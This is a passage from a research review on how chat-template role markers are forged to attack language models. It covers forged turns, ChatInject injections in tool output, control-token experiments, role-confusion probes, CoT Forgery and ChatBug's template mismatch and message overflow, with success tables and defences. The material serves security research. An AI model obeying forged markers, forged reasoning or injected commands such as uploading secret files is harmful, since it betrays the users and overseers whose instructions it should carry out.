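where *m*₁ is a question about the novel, *a* an invented reply and *m*₂ a follow-up. The software adds *b* + *r*₁ in front and *e* + *b* + *r*₂ behind. If the tokenizer converts the typed markers, the model receives exactly the tokens of a conversation in which it has already answered once. Meng and colleagues also found that they could usually tell from a model's answers which of two publicly known templates it used.

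Meng and colleagues tested two kinds of invented conversation. In one, the forged reply contains the opening of a compliant answer, and the user asks the model to continue. This adapts prefilling for attackers who can't write the start of the current reply. In the other, the model does a word-substitution exercise before it answers. They chose this exercise after finding that two Llama models gave a compliant opening a higher probability when harmless text came before the opening.

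The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, for which one attempt produced a response that the classifier LlamaGuard-2 labeled harmful.

| Model | Continue the reply | Delay the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.7% | 73.5% |
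| Gemma-2-9B | 90.6% | 28.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 87.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 46.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 52.8% |

The success rates depend on the classifier used to judge responses. With LlamaGuard-3, a stricter classifier, the delayed attack on GPT-4o had a success rate of 73.9%. But the large differences between models appeared with both classifiers.

Meng and colleagues suggest that developers may have patched the weakness behind the first version of the attack, since it worked on Llama-3-8B and failed completely on Llama-3.1-8B. The larger models don't fit this explanation, because Llama-3-70B already resisted the attack and its successor was more vulnerable, at 21.7%. Meng and colleagues point out that Llama-3-70B has a later knowledge cutoff than Llama-3-8B and may have had newer safety data. That could explain why those two models differed, but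 not why the 70B model became more vulnerable in the next version.

Even on Llama-3.1-8B, which had some protection, the success rate exceeded 40% after ten attempts, with the request reworded each time. A patch may have taught the model to refuse the most direct wording without changing how it treats a half-finished answer.

Another possible explanation is that Llama-3.1-8B became better at ignoring forged system messages, which would stop the attack even if the weakness that Meng and colleagues had in mind was never patched. Besides a half-finished answer, the attack includes a forged system message and invented exchanges in which the assistant promises never to refuse. When Meng and colleagues removed the forged system message, the success rate fell from 57.1% to 1.0% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 90.6% to 86.9% on Gemma-2-9B. They didn't repeat this test on Llama-3.1-8B.

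Meng and colleagues ran the ten-model test through programming interfaces, which accept forged assistant messages directly. The results therefore show how models respond to an invented conversation once they receive it, but not how often typed markers would work on a public website.

### Forged markers in text that an agent retrieves

An attacker can also leave role markers in material that someone else's agent will read. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to summarise hotel reviews, and one review contains an instruction to book an airport shuttle. The agent should treat the review as data, but if the review also contains markers that close the tool result and open a user turn, the instruction may appear to come from the traveller.

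*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested this kind of prompt injection on two benchmarks. InjecAgent gives the agent a single simulated tool response and records whether the agent follows the instruction hidden in that response. AgentDojo has the agent carry out complete tasks, in this case with Slack, travel bookings and bank accounts, and checks whether the attacker achieved their goal.

The baseline attack was a plain-text instruction, preceded by a sentence telling the agent to ignore everything before it. The ChatInject version used the same words but put that sentence in a forged system message and the instruction in a forged user message. The table shows how often each attack achieved the attacker's goal.

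| Model | InjecAgent, plain text | InjecAgent, forged markers | AgentDojo, plain text | AgentDojo, forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 8.5% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| GPT-oss | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama-4 | 50.1% | 79.4% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15.7% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 29.3% |
| Grok-2 | 16.5% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 19.3% |
| Average | 15.1% | 45.9% | 5.2% | 32.1% |

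Forged markers also led agents to complete fewer of their users' tasks. On AgentDojo, Kimi-K2 completed 71.5% of tasks during the plain-text attack and 35.0% when the attack used forged markers.

Chang and colleagues then replaced the short instruction with an invented seven-turn dialogue that made the attacker's request seem authorised. The dialogue succeeded on average in 7.7% of InjecAgent cases when the speakers' roles were written as plain words, and in 52.3% when they were written with forged markers. The persuasive content therefore had little effect on this benchmark until the markers made the dialogue look like a real conversation.

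They attribute Grok-2's small increase on InjecAgent to its template, which has only a light separator between turns. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. On AgentDojo, Grok-2's rate rose by 13 points, close to Llama-4's 16.

#### Markers from another model's template

Chang and colleagues also attacked each model with markers from other models' templates. On InjecAgent, these attacks often succeeded less often than plain text. Llama-4, for example, followed the plain instruction in 50.1% of cases and the versions with foreign markers in 14% to 41%. On AgentDojo, foreign markers outperformed plain text more often than not.

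The attack transferred best between similar templates. The Qwen-3 and Kimi-K2 templates end a turn with the same string. On InjecAgent, Qwen's template raised the attack's success rate against Kimi-K2 from 15.6% to 53.7%, compared with 67.3% for Kimi's own template.

Templates from other models also worked on some models whose own templates are secret. On AgentDojo, the GPT-oss template raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%. Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models use templates close to those of their open relatives. That fits less well with the InjecAgent results, where Grok-3 was far more vulnerable to the template of Google's Gemma-3 (50.9%) than to that of Grok-2 (19.7%). A foreign marker usually isn't a control token in a model's own vocabulary, so models may be responding to any text that looks like a chat template.

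An attacker doesn't need to know which model runs the agent. Text that combined the markers of several templates worked better than plain text on all three models that Chang and colleagues tested.

#### Defences against the attack

Three of the five defences tested on Qwen-3 and Grok-3 change the prompt. One warns the model about injected instructions, one puts delimiters around tool output, and one repeats the user's request after that output. With any of these in place, forged markers succeeded more often than the plain-text attack did with no defence.

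The other two defences were detectors, which scan tool output for signs of injection. Both lowered the success rate of every attack, but they discard the entire output when they flag any part of it, so the agents completed far fewer of their users' tasks. The detectors caught the invented dialogue more often when it had forged markers than when it was plain text, so markers that help persuade the model can also make the attack easier to detect.

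### How much depends on the control token

The ChatInject experiments can't show whether models responded to real control tokens or to the appearance of the markers, because Chang and colleagues sent text to hosted models, whose providers controlled the tokenization. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the two by running open-weight models themselves and choosing the token numbers.

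They placed the same forged markers in InjecAgent's tool responses, encoded either as control tokens or as ordinary text. Another version used role names in plain words instead of markers. The table shows how often each version led the agent to call a harmful tool.

| Model | Control tokens | Same characters as ordinary text | Role names in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
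| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Encoding a marker as ordinary text also lengthens the prompt by 7 to 33 tokens. To check whether the added length affected the success rate, Zhan and colleagues kept the control tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere into the same number of extra pieces. This changed the success rate by at most 1.7 points, so the loss of the control tokens must explain nearly all of the drop.

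Qwen3-8B was the exception because it could infer from the text that a new turn was supposed to have begun. It normally writes out some reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed this reasoning, the success rate of the attack with ordinary text fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the attack with control tokens became slightly more successful.

A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned during training. In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues replaced only the vectors at the forged markers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 96.1% of the time with the vector of a different control token and 98.4% with that of the most similar ordinary token, but only 58.4% with the average of the vectors for the marker's text pieces. The model evidently responds to a certain kind of input vector, which tokens other than the official one can also have.

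Post-training seems to strengthen this response. In three pairs of base and chat models, the chat model favoured the attacker's tool more strongly than the base model did when the markers were control tokens rather than text. Zhan and colleagues suggest that control tokens appear only at real turn boundaries during post-training, so models learn to treat them as a reliable sign of a new speaker.

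At first, Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect from real control tokens. They hid an instruction to print a meaningless code in text that five models were supposed to classify or answer questions about. The models printed the code 62.4% of the time without markers, 92.8% with a user turn forged in ordinary text, and 99.9% with one forged using real control tokens. Imitating the markers in ordinary text added about 30 percentage points, and using real control tokens added only 7 more.

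The two studies' results probably differ because Yang and colleagues' setup did little to make models ignore the instruction. Printing a code is harmless, and the system message didn't warn about instructions in the text. When they added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the plain instruction only 4.1% of the time. It still obeyed 98.3% of the time after a forged turn with control tokens, and 50.0% of the time when the same markers were ordinary text. This gap between control tokens and ordinary text is close to the one Zhan and colleagues measured on the same model. Control tokens seem to matter most when the model would otherwise ignore the instruction.

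Neither study measured refusals of harmful questions. The nearest evidence is Ackerman and Panickssery's many-shot experiment, in which real markers worked far better than improvised ones, but the two kinds of marker also differed in wording.

### Removing or escaping the markers

A service can delete typed markers, replace them with a placeholder, swap their characters for look-alikes (often called escaping), or keep the text and encode it without control tokens. Yang and colleagues compared all four, using the original system message and no added warning. The last column gives the models' accuracy when users asked them to copy, count or edit markers in a text, as a programmer might.

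| Treatment | Forged user turn | Forged system turn | Forged tool result | Accuracy on text containing markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 46.9% | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Delete | 74.6% | 64.5% | 34.0% | 2.2% |
| Placeholder | 77.8% | 61.8% | 64.4% | 23.0% |
| Look-alike characters | 94.7% | 59.7% | 23.8% | 24.1% |
| Encode as ordinary text | 92.8% | 68.0% | 7.4% | 59.9% |

Encoding the markers as ordinary text preserved the user's message best. It stopped nearly all attacks that used forged tool results, though only two of the five models had a tool role to forge. It barely helped against forged user turns. Deleting the markers helped more with these, but the attack still worked more often than the instruction alone, perhaps because the role names and the invented reply remained in the text.

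All four treatments made the forged system turn more effective on average. Yang and colleagues note that once the markers no longer end the user's turn, the whole forged passage stays inside that turn, and the model may treat it as part of the current request. A service that prevents forged boundaries can therefore make a particular attack more successful, at least when nothing else in the prompt warns the model.

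Filters that search for exact strings also miss altered markers, which may still work. When Chang and colleagues changed a tenth of the characters in their markers at random, the attack still succeeded more often than plain text on all three models they tested. A filter would still catch any markers that stayed intact, and some probably did, since a twelve-character string has about a 28% chance of escaping change (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). When Chang and colleagues replaced the characters with Unicode look-alikes instead, the success rate on AgentDojo fell to roughly the plain-text level, from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen-3 and from 51.4% to 0.3% on GPT-oss.

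Attackers can also adapt to a tokenizer that never produces control tokens from typed text. Zhan and colleagues searched more than a hundred alternative spellings of the markers for each model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best spelling succeeded in 92.2% of cases, compared with 98.0% without the tokenizer defense. On three of the four models, the best spelling used ordinary words or fragments whose vectors resemble those of control tokens. A service can't ban these without interfering with normal messages.

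Many attacks need only a rough imitation of role markers. In Yang and colleagues' tests without a warning in the system message, misspelled markers worked 93.0% of the time under all four treatments, because they contained no control token or exact string to remove. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhan and colleagues' attack succeeded in about half the cases using only role names written as plain words, which can appear in user messages and web pages for many innocent reasons.

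## Ordinary text that sounds like another role

A model that responds to misspelled markers and plain role names must be identifying the speaker from cues other than control tokens, and an attacker can imitate those cues.

### Transcripts that pass for history

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, studied an attacker who can only type into a text box and knows nothing about the model's template. The attacker writes a fake conversation inside one user message, putting a label such as "USER" or "ASSISTANT" before each turn and separators between turns.

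To find out whether models take such a transcript for real history, Wei and colleagues used a memory test. With a bookshop's assistant, it would work like this:

1. The assistant and a customer have a real exchange about opening hours.
2. The customer's next message contains a transcript of a different exchange, about gift vouchers, and asks the assistant to repeat its last reply word for word.
3. The transcript passes if the assistant returns more than half the tokens of the invented reply and less than half of those of the real one.

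A second language model proposed labels and separators and revised the most successful ones. The best format for each of eight models passed 82–99% of the time. The best format for GPT-3.5 passed 98% of the time, and its labels were just the words "USER" and "ASSISTANT" between decorative marks.

Formats borrowed from other models usually worked too, with some odd exceptions. Vicuna, an open model, uses a format that labels the speakers in plain words. That format worked 73–97% of the time on seven models but only 1% on Gemma-2-9B. Llama-2's format worked 88% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 1% on Vicuna-13B, although the two Vicuna models share a template.

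Wei and colleagues also varied one part of the format at a time in an attack that made harmful requests, and counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success. The labels mattered somewhat more than the separators. On Llama-2-13B, success ranged from 73% to 93% with different labels and from 83% to 96% with different separators, while on GPT-3.5 the labels made no difference. The format probably matters more than these rates suggest, because the attack also replaced sensitive words with placeholders, which often worked without any transcript. When the attack used a forged agreement without placeholders, switching Vicuna-13B from its own format to Llama-2's lowered the success rate from 95% to 83%, and switching to ChatGPT's lowered it to 68%.

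A model can treat a transcript as conversation history and still refuse. Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B passed the memory test 92% and 95% of the time, respectively, with the format that worked best for each. But a forged agreement combined with a plain command to ignore instructions got past their refusals only 1% and 0% of the time.

The memory test is also imperfect, because a model that knows the user wrote the transcript may still repeat the invented reply if the user seems to want that. In a more informative comparison, Wei and colleagues gave four models the same labels and messages, but openly asked them to continue a conversation that the user had supplied. Three complied less often than with the disguised transcript (39% against 91% for ChatGLM2-6B), and one complied more often. This suggests that disguising the source usually helps, though the open request may have made the models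 more likely to refuse for other reasons. All these models are now several generations old.

### How role probes work

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose a general explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that models identify the speaker mainly by how the text sounds, and that style outweighs the role markers when the two conflict. They call the result role confusion, meaning that the model internally represents text as coming from a role other than the one its markers give.

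To measure this, they trained role probes, which are simple classifiers that take a token's activations as input and estimate its role. For activations *h* and a role *r*, the probe computes

*P*(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ),

where the sum runs over all the roles *s*: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Training sets the weights *w* and *b*. The probability for "reasoning" is the token's reasoning score (the paper calls it "CoTness", after "chain of thought"), and the other roles have scores of the same kind.

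A probe trained on real conversations could reach high accuracy without responding to the role markers, because text inside user markers also sounds like a user and the probe could simply recognise questions and requests. Ye and colleagues avoided this by making five copies of each of 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapping each copy in a different role's markers. The copies contain the same words, so a probe can tell them apart only by the markers' effect on the activations. The training data excluded the markers' own tokens, and random filler text kept the probes from using a passage's position as a clue.

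### One conversation with three sets of markers

The researchers first applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b reasoned before each answer. With the correct markers, the reasoning passages averaged a reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the answers. The probes had not been trained on conversations, so this was a good sign that they worked.

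The reasoning passages still scored 83% with every marker removed, even though removing them should have destroyed the signal. Finally, Ye and colleagues put the whole conversation inside a single user turn. The reasoning passages again scored 85%, and their average user score was only 2%.

A larger test covered 200 conversations and four models. The table shows the scores of messages written by real users, first inside user markers and then with the whole conversation marked as tool output.

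| Model | User score, user markers | User score, tool markers | Tool score, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The markers had some effect, since the tool scores had been between 0% and 5.3% inside user markers. Style had a much larger effect, as the models' own answers kept assistant scores of 85–98% even when marked as tool output.

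This test did not include reasoning passages. In a write-up for a wider audience, Ye and colleagues note that user and assistant text were easy to separate in every model they tested, but that reasoning was less often separable and that the separation was unusually clean in gpt-oss-20b. The striking result for reasoning comes from gpt-oss-20b, so it reflects a favourable case.

Blogger Simon Willison (2026) took the paper as confirmation that models can't tell their own privileged text from untrusted input. The probes don't establish that much. Suppose a probe's score for "reasoning" is

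score = *a* · *M* + *c* · *S*,

where *M* is 1 inside reasoning markers and 0 elsewhere, and *S* measures how much the text sounds like reasoning. In the training data, *S* is the same for every copy of a passage. Training therefore makes *a* large but has no reason to make *c* small. The experiments show that *c* is in fact large, which is an interesting discovery about how models represent roles. But a different probe might combine the same activations so that *c* is zero and *a* is not, and it would then identify the markers whatever the style. Researchers could look for one by training on reasoning, questions and answers placed in each other's markers.

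Models' behaviour also suggests that they keep track of real markers. For example, Zhan and colleagues' forged turns worked far less often on Llama-3.1-8B when they lacked real control tokens. The paper's claim that sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one is therefore too strong, at least for that model.

### Forged reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to act on the conclusions of the reasoning they write before answering. Ye and colleagues exploit this with an attack they call CoT Forgery. In the bookshop example, a customer would ask for the ending of a novel and add a paragraph of invented reasoning, written in the model's clipped style, that concludes the rules allow the request. The whole message is inside the user's turn, but if the model recognizes its own reasoning by style, it treats the invented conclusion as one it has already reached.

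They tested this on six OpenAI models using StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests. A second language model wrote the forged reasoning, and an AI judge counted a response as a success only if it supplied the harmful information. Without a forgery, the models complied with 0–4% of requests. With one, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17–52%, and o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models with more than 80%. The attack also succeeded 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2 and 74% on MiniMax-M2.

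Forged reasoning also worked on agents. Ye and colleagues had agents summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked in at most 2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it worked in 26%. With forged reasoning added, it worked in 56–70%.

The quality of the argument made little difference. Forged reasoning that justified the request by saying the user owned a lucky coin or wore a green shirt succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for more plausible justifications. Ye and colleagues infer that the models didn't examine the forged text as they would a stranger's claim.

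The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. When the second language model rewrote them in normal language but kept their arguments, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Ye and colleagues also changed one feature at a time on gpt-oss-20b.

| Change to the forged reasoning | Reasoning score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 61% |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75% | 58% |
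| Most typical two-word phrase replaced | 65% | 42% |
| Five most typical phrases replaced | 60% | 42% |
| Clipped syntax turned into full sentences | 42% | 26% |
| Complete rewrite | 20% | 10% |

The 61% in the first row is hard to reconcile with the paper's rate of over 80% for the same model in the main test. The order of the rows is still informative, because success never rises as the reasoning score falls.

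A cue can be as small as a missing space. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning starts directly after a marker, so its first word has no space before it. "The" without a leading space is a different token from "The" with one, and only the version without the space strongly raised the reasoning score.

Across the StrongREJECT requests, the forged passages had an average reasoning score of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten forgeries. Ye and colleagues grouped all 626 attempts, an original and a rewritten forgery for each request, by the score of the forged text. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. They could compute this score before the model began its response.

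The score typically started low and climbed as a forged passage went on. Ye and colleagues speculate that a similar build-up might help explain many-shot jailbreaking, but they did not test this.

### Claiming a role in plain words

People write to chatbots in many styles, so an attacker has no single style to copy in order to sound like "the user". For ordinary prompt injections, Ye and colleagues therefore varied the role they assigned to the text. They wrote 212 templates around the same command to upload a file. Some attributed the text to the user in a plain sentence, some attributed it to a tool, some used another model's markers, and some gave no role.

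The user score was computed only from the command's tokens. The command never changed, so differences in its score had to come from its surroundings, which included the template and the web page. Templates that named the user made up 24% of the total and all of the top 5%.

They then ran 1,000 attempts on an agent based on gpt-oss-20b. The command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The score also predicted success among templates that claimed the same role. In a statistical model that controlled for the claimed role, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about 1.8 times as high when the user score was ten percentage points higher (*e*^(0.1 × 6.01)).

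Position in the text is another cue to role. In scrambled conversations without markers, gpt-oss-20b's system score was close to 100% for the earliest tokens and fell almost steadily after that. A correctly marked system message scored only about 5% when it began 100 tokens into the text. System messages normally come first, so a model can learn to identify them by position and rarely be wrong.

### Does role confusion cause compliance?

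These experiments show that the scores predict success, but Ye and colleagues make the stronger claim that role confusion causes it. The rewritten forgeries can't establish causation, because rewriting changes not only perceived role but also sentence length, vocabulary and tone, any of which might affect compliance directly. The rise from 9% to 90% has the same problem, since it combines original forgeries with rewritten ones, which were already known to fail more often.

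Mogford, a professional AI security tester, posted a small replication on the forum LessWrong, using gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful requests. The main results were in the same direction as the original's, but the reasoning score no longer predicted success when Mogford compared only attacks written in the same style.

Mogford then tried to change the score while leaving the text alone. The first method, steering, pushes the model's activations along the direction that the probe uses. This moved the score but not the success rate. That result would be evidence against the causal claim only if steering could change compliance, so Mogford checked the method by steering along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which ought to change compliance if any direction does. This had little effect. Pushing rewritten forgeries towards compliance lowered their success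 rate from 25% to 19%, and pushing original ones towards refusal lowered theirs from 75% to 62%. Steering was evidently too weak to show anything about role.

The second method replaced the activations of a forged passage with those of its rewritten version. The attack's success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much, so the drop can't be attributed to perceived role.

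Mogford reaches no conclusion, but sees two hints that role confusion only accompanies the real cause. First, role confusion does not predict success within a single style. Second, about 95% of the difference between the activations of original and rewritten passages lies outside the directions that the probes use. The second hint is weak, because a rewrite changes many things unrelated to role, and the activations represent those too.

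Charles Ye, the paper's first author, replied under the name charlescye. He agreed that the probes measure a by-product of the model's role representation, so steering along the probe's direction needn't change the model's behaviour. His team's steering results had looked good at first but weren't robust. He also conceded that rewriting a forgery changes many things at once, and based the causal claim mainly on the 212 templates.

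That argument borrows from economics, where researchers often can't control a cause directly, so they use an outside influence on it, called an instrument. Here the instrument *Z* is the wording around the command, *X* is the role the model perceives, and *Y* is whether the agent obeys. If *Z* changes *X*, and *Z* can affect *Y* only through *X*, then a link between *Z* and *Y* shows that *X* affects *Y*. Ye argues that any rival cause would have to respond to real role markers, respond to claims about roles, and influence compliance, and that anything with all three properties would be role identity or a part of it.

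The weak point is the condition that *Z* affects *Y* only through *X*. An agent might correctly recognise a web page as tool output but still accept the page's claim that the following text comes from the user. The wording would then have deceived the agent about the command's source without making it confuse the two roles. Some templates may also make a command look like an instruction to carry out, and others like quoted data. The experiment is convincing evidence that a plain-text claim about a role can change both the scores and the agent's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the change in scores causes the change in behaviour.

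### Perceiving a role and recognising an attack

According to Ye and colleagues, a model can resist a prompt injection in two ways. It can detect that a command is in a tool result, where commands have no authority, and ignore it regardless of its content. Or it can recognise the command as a known type of attack. An agent that had learned only to recognise requests for password files as attacks would ignore such a request on a web page, but might still follow a command there to book an airport shuttle.

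Ye and colleagues conclude that current models depend on recognizing attacks they have seen before. This would explain why models do well on fixed benchmarks and badly against people who keep rewording an attack. However, a model could also refuse to upload secrets because the action is dangerous whoever requests it, and it could do so without identifying the text's role correctly or remembering the attack.

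Work on newer models supports the distinction itself. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five signals inside two open-weight models released in 2026, using 2,000 prompt injections per model and 1,000 harmless inputs. The table shows three of the signals. The role probe measures how much the untrusted text resembles system text. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention, which it uses to draw on earlier tokens, shifts from the original task to the untrusted text. PIShield is a classifier trained to detect injections. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance.

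| Signal | Model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention Tracker | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 0.82 | 0.98 |

PIShield was better at detecting failed attacks, perhaps because obvious injections are easy both to detect and to reject. The role probe was better at detecting successful attacks, as expected from role confusion, though the difference was small on Gemma. Attention Tracker outperformed the role probe on successful attacks in both models, so perceived role is not the best available predictor. The comparison doesn't strictly replicate the work of Ye and colleagues, who measured user and reasoning scores. It also provides little evidence about causation, because the successful and failed attacks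 may have differed in wording, length or type.

A model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues (2026) on 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B received an injection and a probe detected it. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly noted the risk but did not act defensively.

Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, apparently because they have learned to recognize reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. The paper gives no success rates for these newer models, so outsiders can't tell how complete the protection is or whether a closer imitation would defeat it.

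They also think this kind of defence may make a model act less consistently on its real conclusions, because a model that can't reliably tell forged reasoning from its own has to treat both with suspicion. Developers and researchers who read a model's reasoning to find out why it did something would then learn less from it. charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks is already having this effect, but his evidence is anecdotal.

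Role confusion can also arise without an attacker. Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude, in its own turn, writes something that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real instruction. An agent that did this could approve its own actions, and no filter on incoming text would catch it.

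## Wrong templates and overflowing messages: the ChatBug experiments

Forged turns and imitated reasoning work when the model mistakes false content for part of an ordinary conversation. An attacker who controls the raw sequence can also leave out the ordinary format. *ChatBug*, which Jiang and colleagues published in June 2024 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, is the founding study of this kind of attack. Developers have since replaced all eight models in the study, so its success rates are a poor guide to current products, but researchers still compare new attacks with it.

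### A format that binds only the model

The paper's thesis is that developers train the model to follow a template, but users don't have to. Often nothing checks whether an incoming request follows the template, so someone who knows it can depart from it on purpose.

An ordinary request has the form *x* = *b* + *r*₁ + *m* + *e* + *b* + *r*₂. In a format mismatch, the attacker changes or omits some of the markers:

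*x*′ = *b*′ + *r*₁′ + *m* + *e*′ + *b*′ + *r*₂′.

If they omit all of them, only *m* remains. A bookshop's assistant would then receive the question "How does the novel end?" with nothing to show that a customer asked it or that a reply should follow.

In a message overflow, the attacker keeps every marker and writes past the last one:

*x*′ = *b* + *r*₁ + *m* + *e* + *b* + *r*₂ + *s*.

Here *s* is the start of the reply the attacker wants, such as "Sure, here is how the novel ends". The model continues from there, and a few words are often enough because a reply that begins by agreeing rarely turns into a refusal.

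Jiang and colleagues attribute both attacks, and the success of several earlier ones, to a weakness created by chat templates. This is convincing for format mismatch. Message overflow, however, leaves the template intact and relies on the model's tendency to continue the preceding text, which base models share. All eight models in the study use templates, so the study doesn't compare them with a chat model that never had one.

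### Eight models and six attacks

The open models were Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The closed ones were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. Each model received the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, first normally and then with each attack its interface allowed.

The experiments tested three kinds of format mismatch: removing all the markers, using Vicuna's plain-word template, and using ChatML, a more elaborate template from OpenAI. None of the four open models has control tokens for ChatML, so their tokenizers split its turn markers into ordinary pieces of text.

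The three kinds of overflow used different openings. The first always used "Sure, here is". The second used the openings that come with AdvBench, which restate the particular request. For the third, a model without safety training generated five different openings for each request.

Jiang and colleagues scored every response in two ways. In the tables below, the first figure in each cell is the share of responses without a refusal phrase, and the second is the share that the classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled harmful.

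### Removing the template and replacing it

| Model | Own template | No template | Vicuna's template | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.6% / 3.7% | 90.6% / 40.4% | (its own) | 52.3% / 37.9% |
| Mistral | 24.0% / 22.9% | 65.2% / 55.6% | 10.8% / 4.6% | 12.9% / 9.0% |
| Llama-2 | 0.4% / 0.0% | 17.1% / 12.7% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 5.6% / 3.3% |
| Llama-3 | 1.1% / 0.0% | 65.4% / 50.0% | 1.2% / 1.5% | 1.3% / 0.2% |

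Removing the template weakened refusals in all four models. Llama-3 refused almost every request under its own template, but without one it gave harmful responses to half of them.

Replacing the template had a very different effect. Llama-3 refused about as reliably with Vicuna's template or ChatML as with its own. About 99% of the responses contained a refusal phrase, so they weren't garbled text that happened to be harmless, which the script would have counted as non-refusals. Mistral complied with nearly a quarter of the requests under its own template and refused more often under either foreign one.

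Jiang and colleagues conclude from this that safety training transfers between templates, probably because a foreign template still looks like an exchange between a user and an assistant. Their conclusion fits Llama-3 and Mistral. It fits Llama-2 less well, since ChatML raised its non-refusal rate from 0.4% to 5.6%. It doesn't fit Vicuna, which failed to refuse half of the requests in ChatML.

In the measurements, Llama-3 hardly ever gave a harmful response when a request arrived in ChatML instead of its own template. The 0.2% in the table is one response among 520. The paper's illustration of a format mismatch gives the opposite impression, because it shows Llama-3 refusing a request in its own template and complying with the same request in ChatML. Llama-3's refusals were vulnerable to missing markers, but the illustration shows wrong ones.

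### Vicuna's harmless non-refusals

Without a template, 90.6% of Vicuna's responses contained no refusal phrase, but the classifier judged only 40.4% of all 520 responses harmful. At least 261 responses therefore contained no refusal phrase and were not judged harmful.

The most likely explanation is that many of them weren't answers, because a model without its usual markers tends to ramble. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sent Llama-3 a harmful question without a template, and it kept repeating one meaningless phrase.

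This gap probably doesn't come from the classifier missing harmful text. When Vicuna received its own template and the opening "Sure, here is", 98.5% of its responses contained no refusal phrase and the same classifier labelled 89.4% harmful, so it could evidently detect harm when Vicuna gave a proper answer.

Shen and colleagues also compared refusal matching with human judgement on 520 responses that models gave under altered templates. Refusal matching missed 22% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 11% of the failures as successes. The second error is probably more common when there is no template.

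### The same attacks on newer models

Shen and colleagues repeated the three mismatch attacks on six open models, including two from the original study. They used a script that checks for typical signs of compliance as well as refusal phrases, and they counted meaningless repetition as a failure. When each model used its own template, five of the six complied with fewer than 3% of the AdvBench requests, and the sixth, DeepSeek-7B, complied with 11.7%.

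| Model | No template | The two replacement templates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28.85% | 0.96% and 4.04% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.12% | 5.77% and 1.54% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73.08% | 12.88% and 26.73% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.54% | 19.42% and 27.12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.78% | 1.35% and 7.88% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.50% | 56.73% and 37.50% |

The replacements were again Vicuna's template and ChatML, but the paper's table and text disagree about which rate belongs to which.

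The results for the two Llama models match the original ones, and DeepSeek-7B follows the same pattern. The other three models don't. Removing the template barely affected Qwen2.5, and on Gemma-3 it made little difference whether the template was missing or foreign. Qwen3 was several times more vulnerable with a replacement template than with none.

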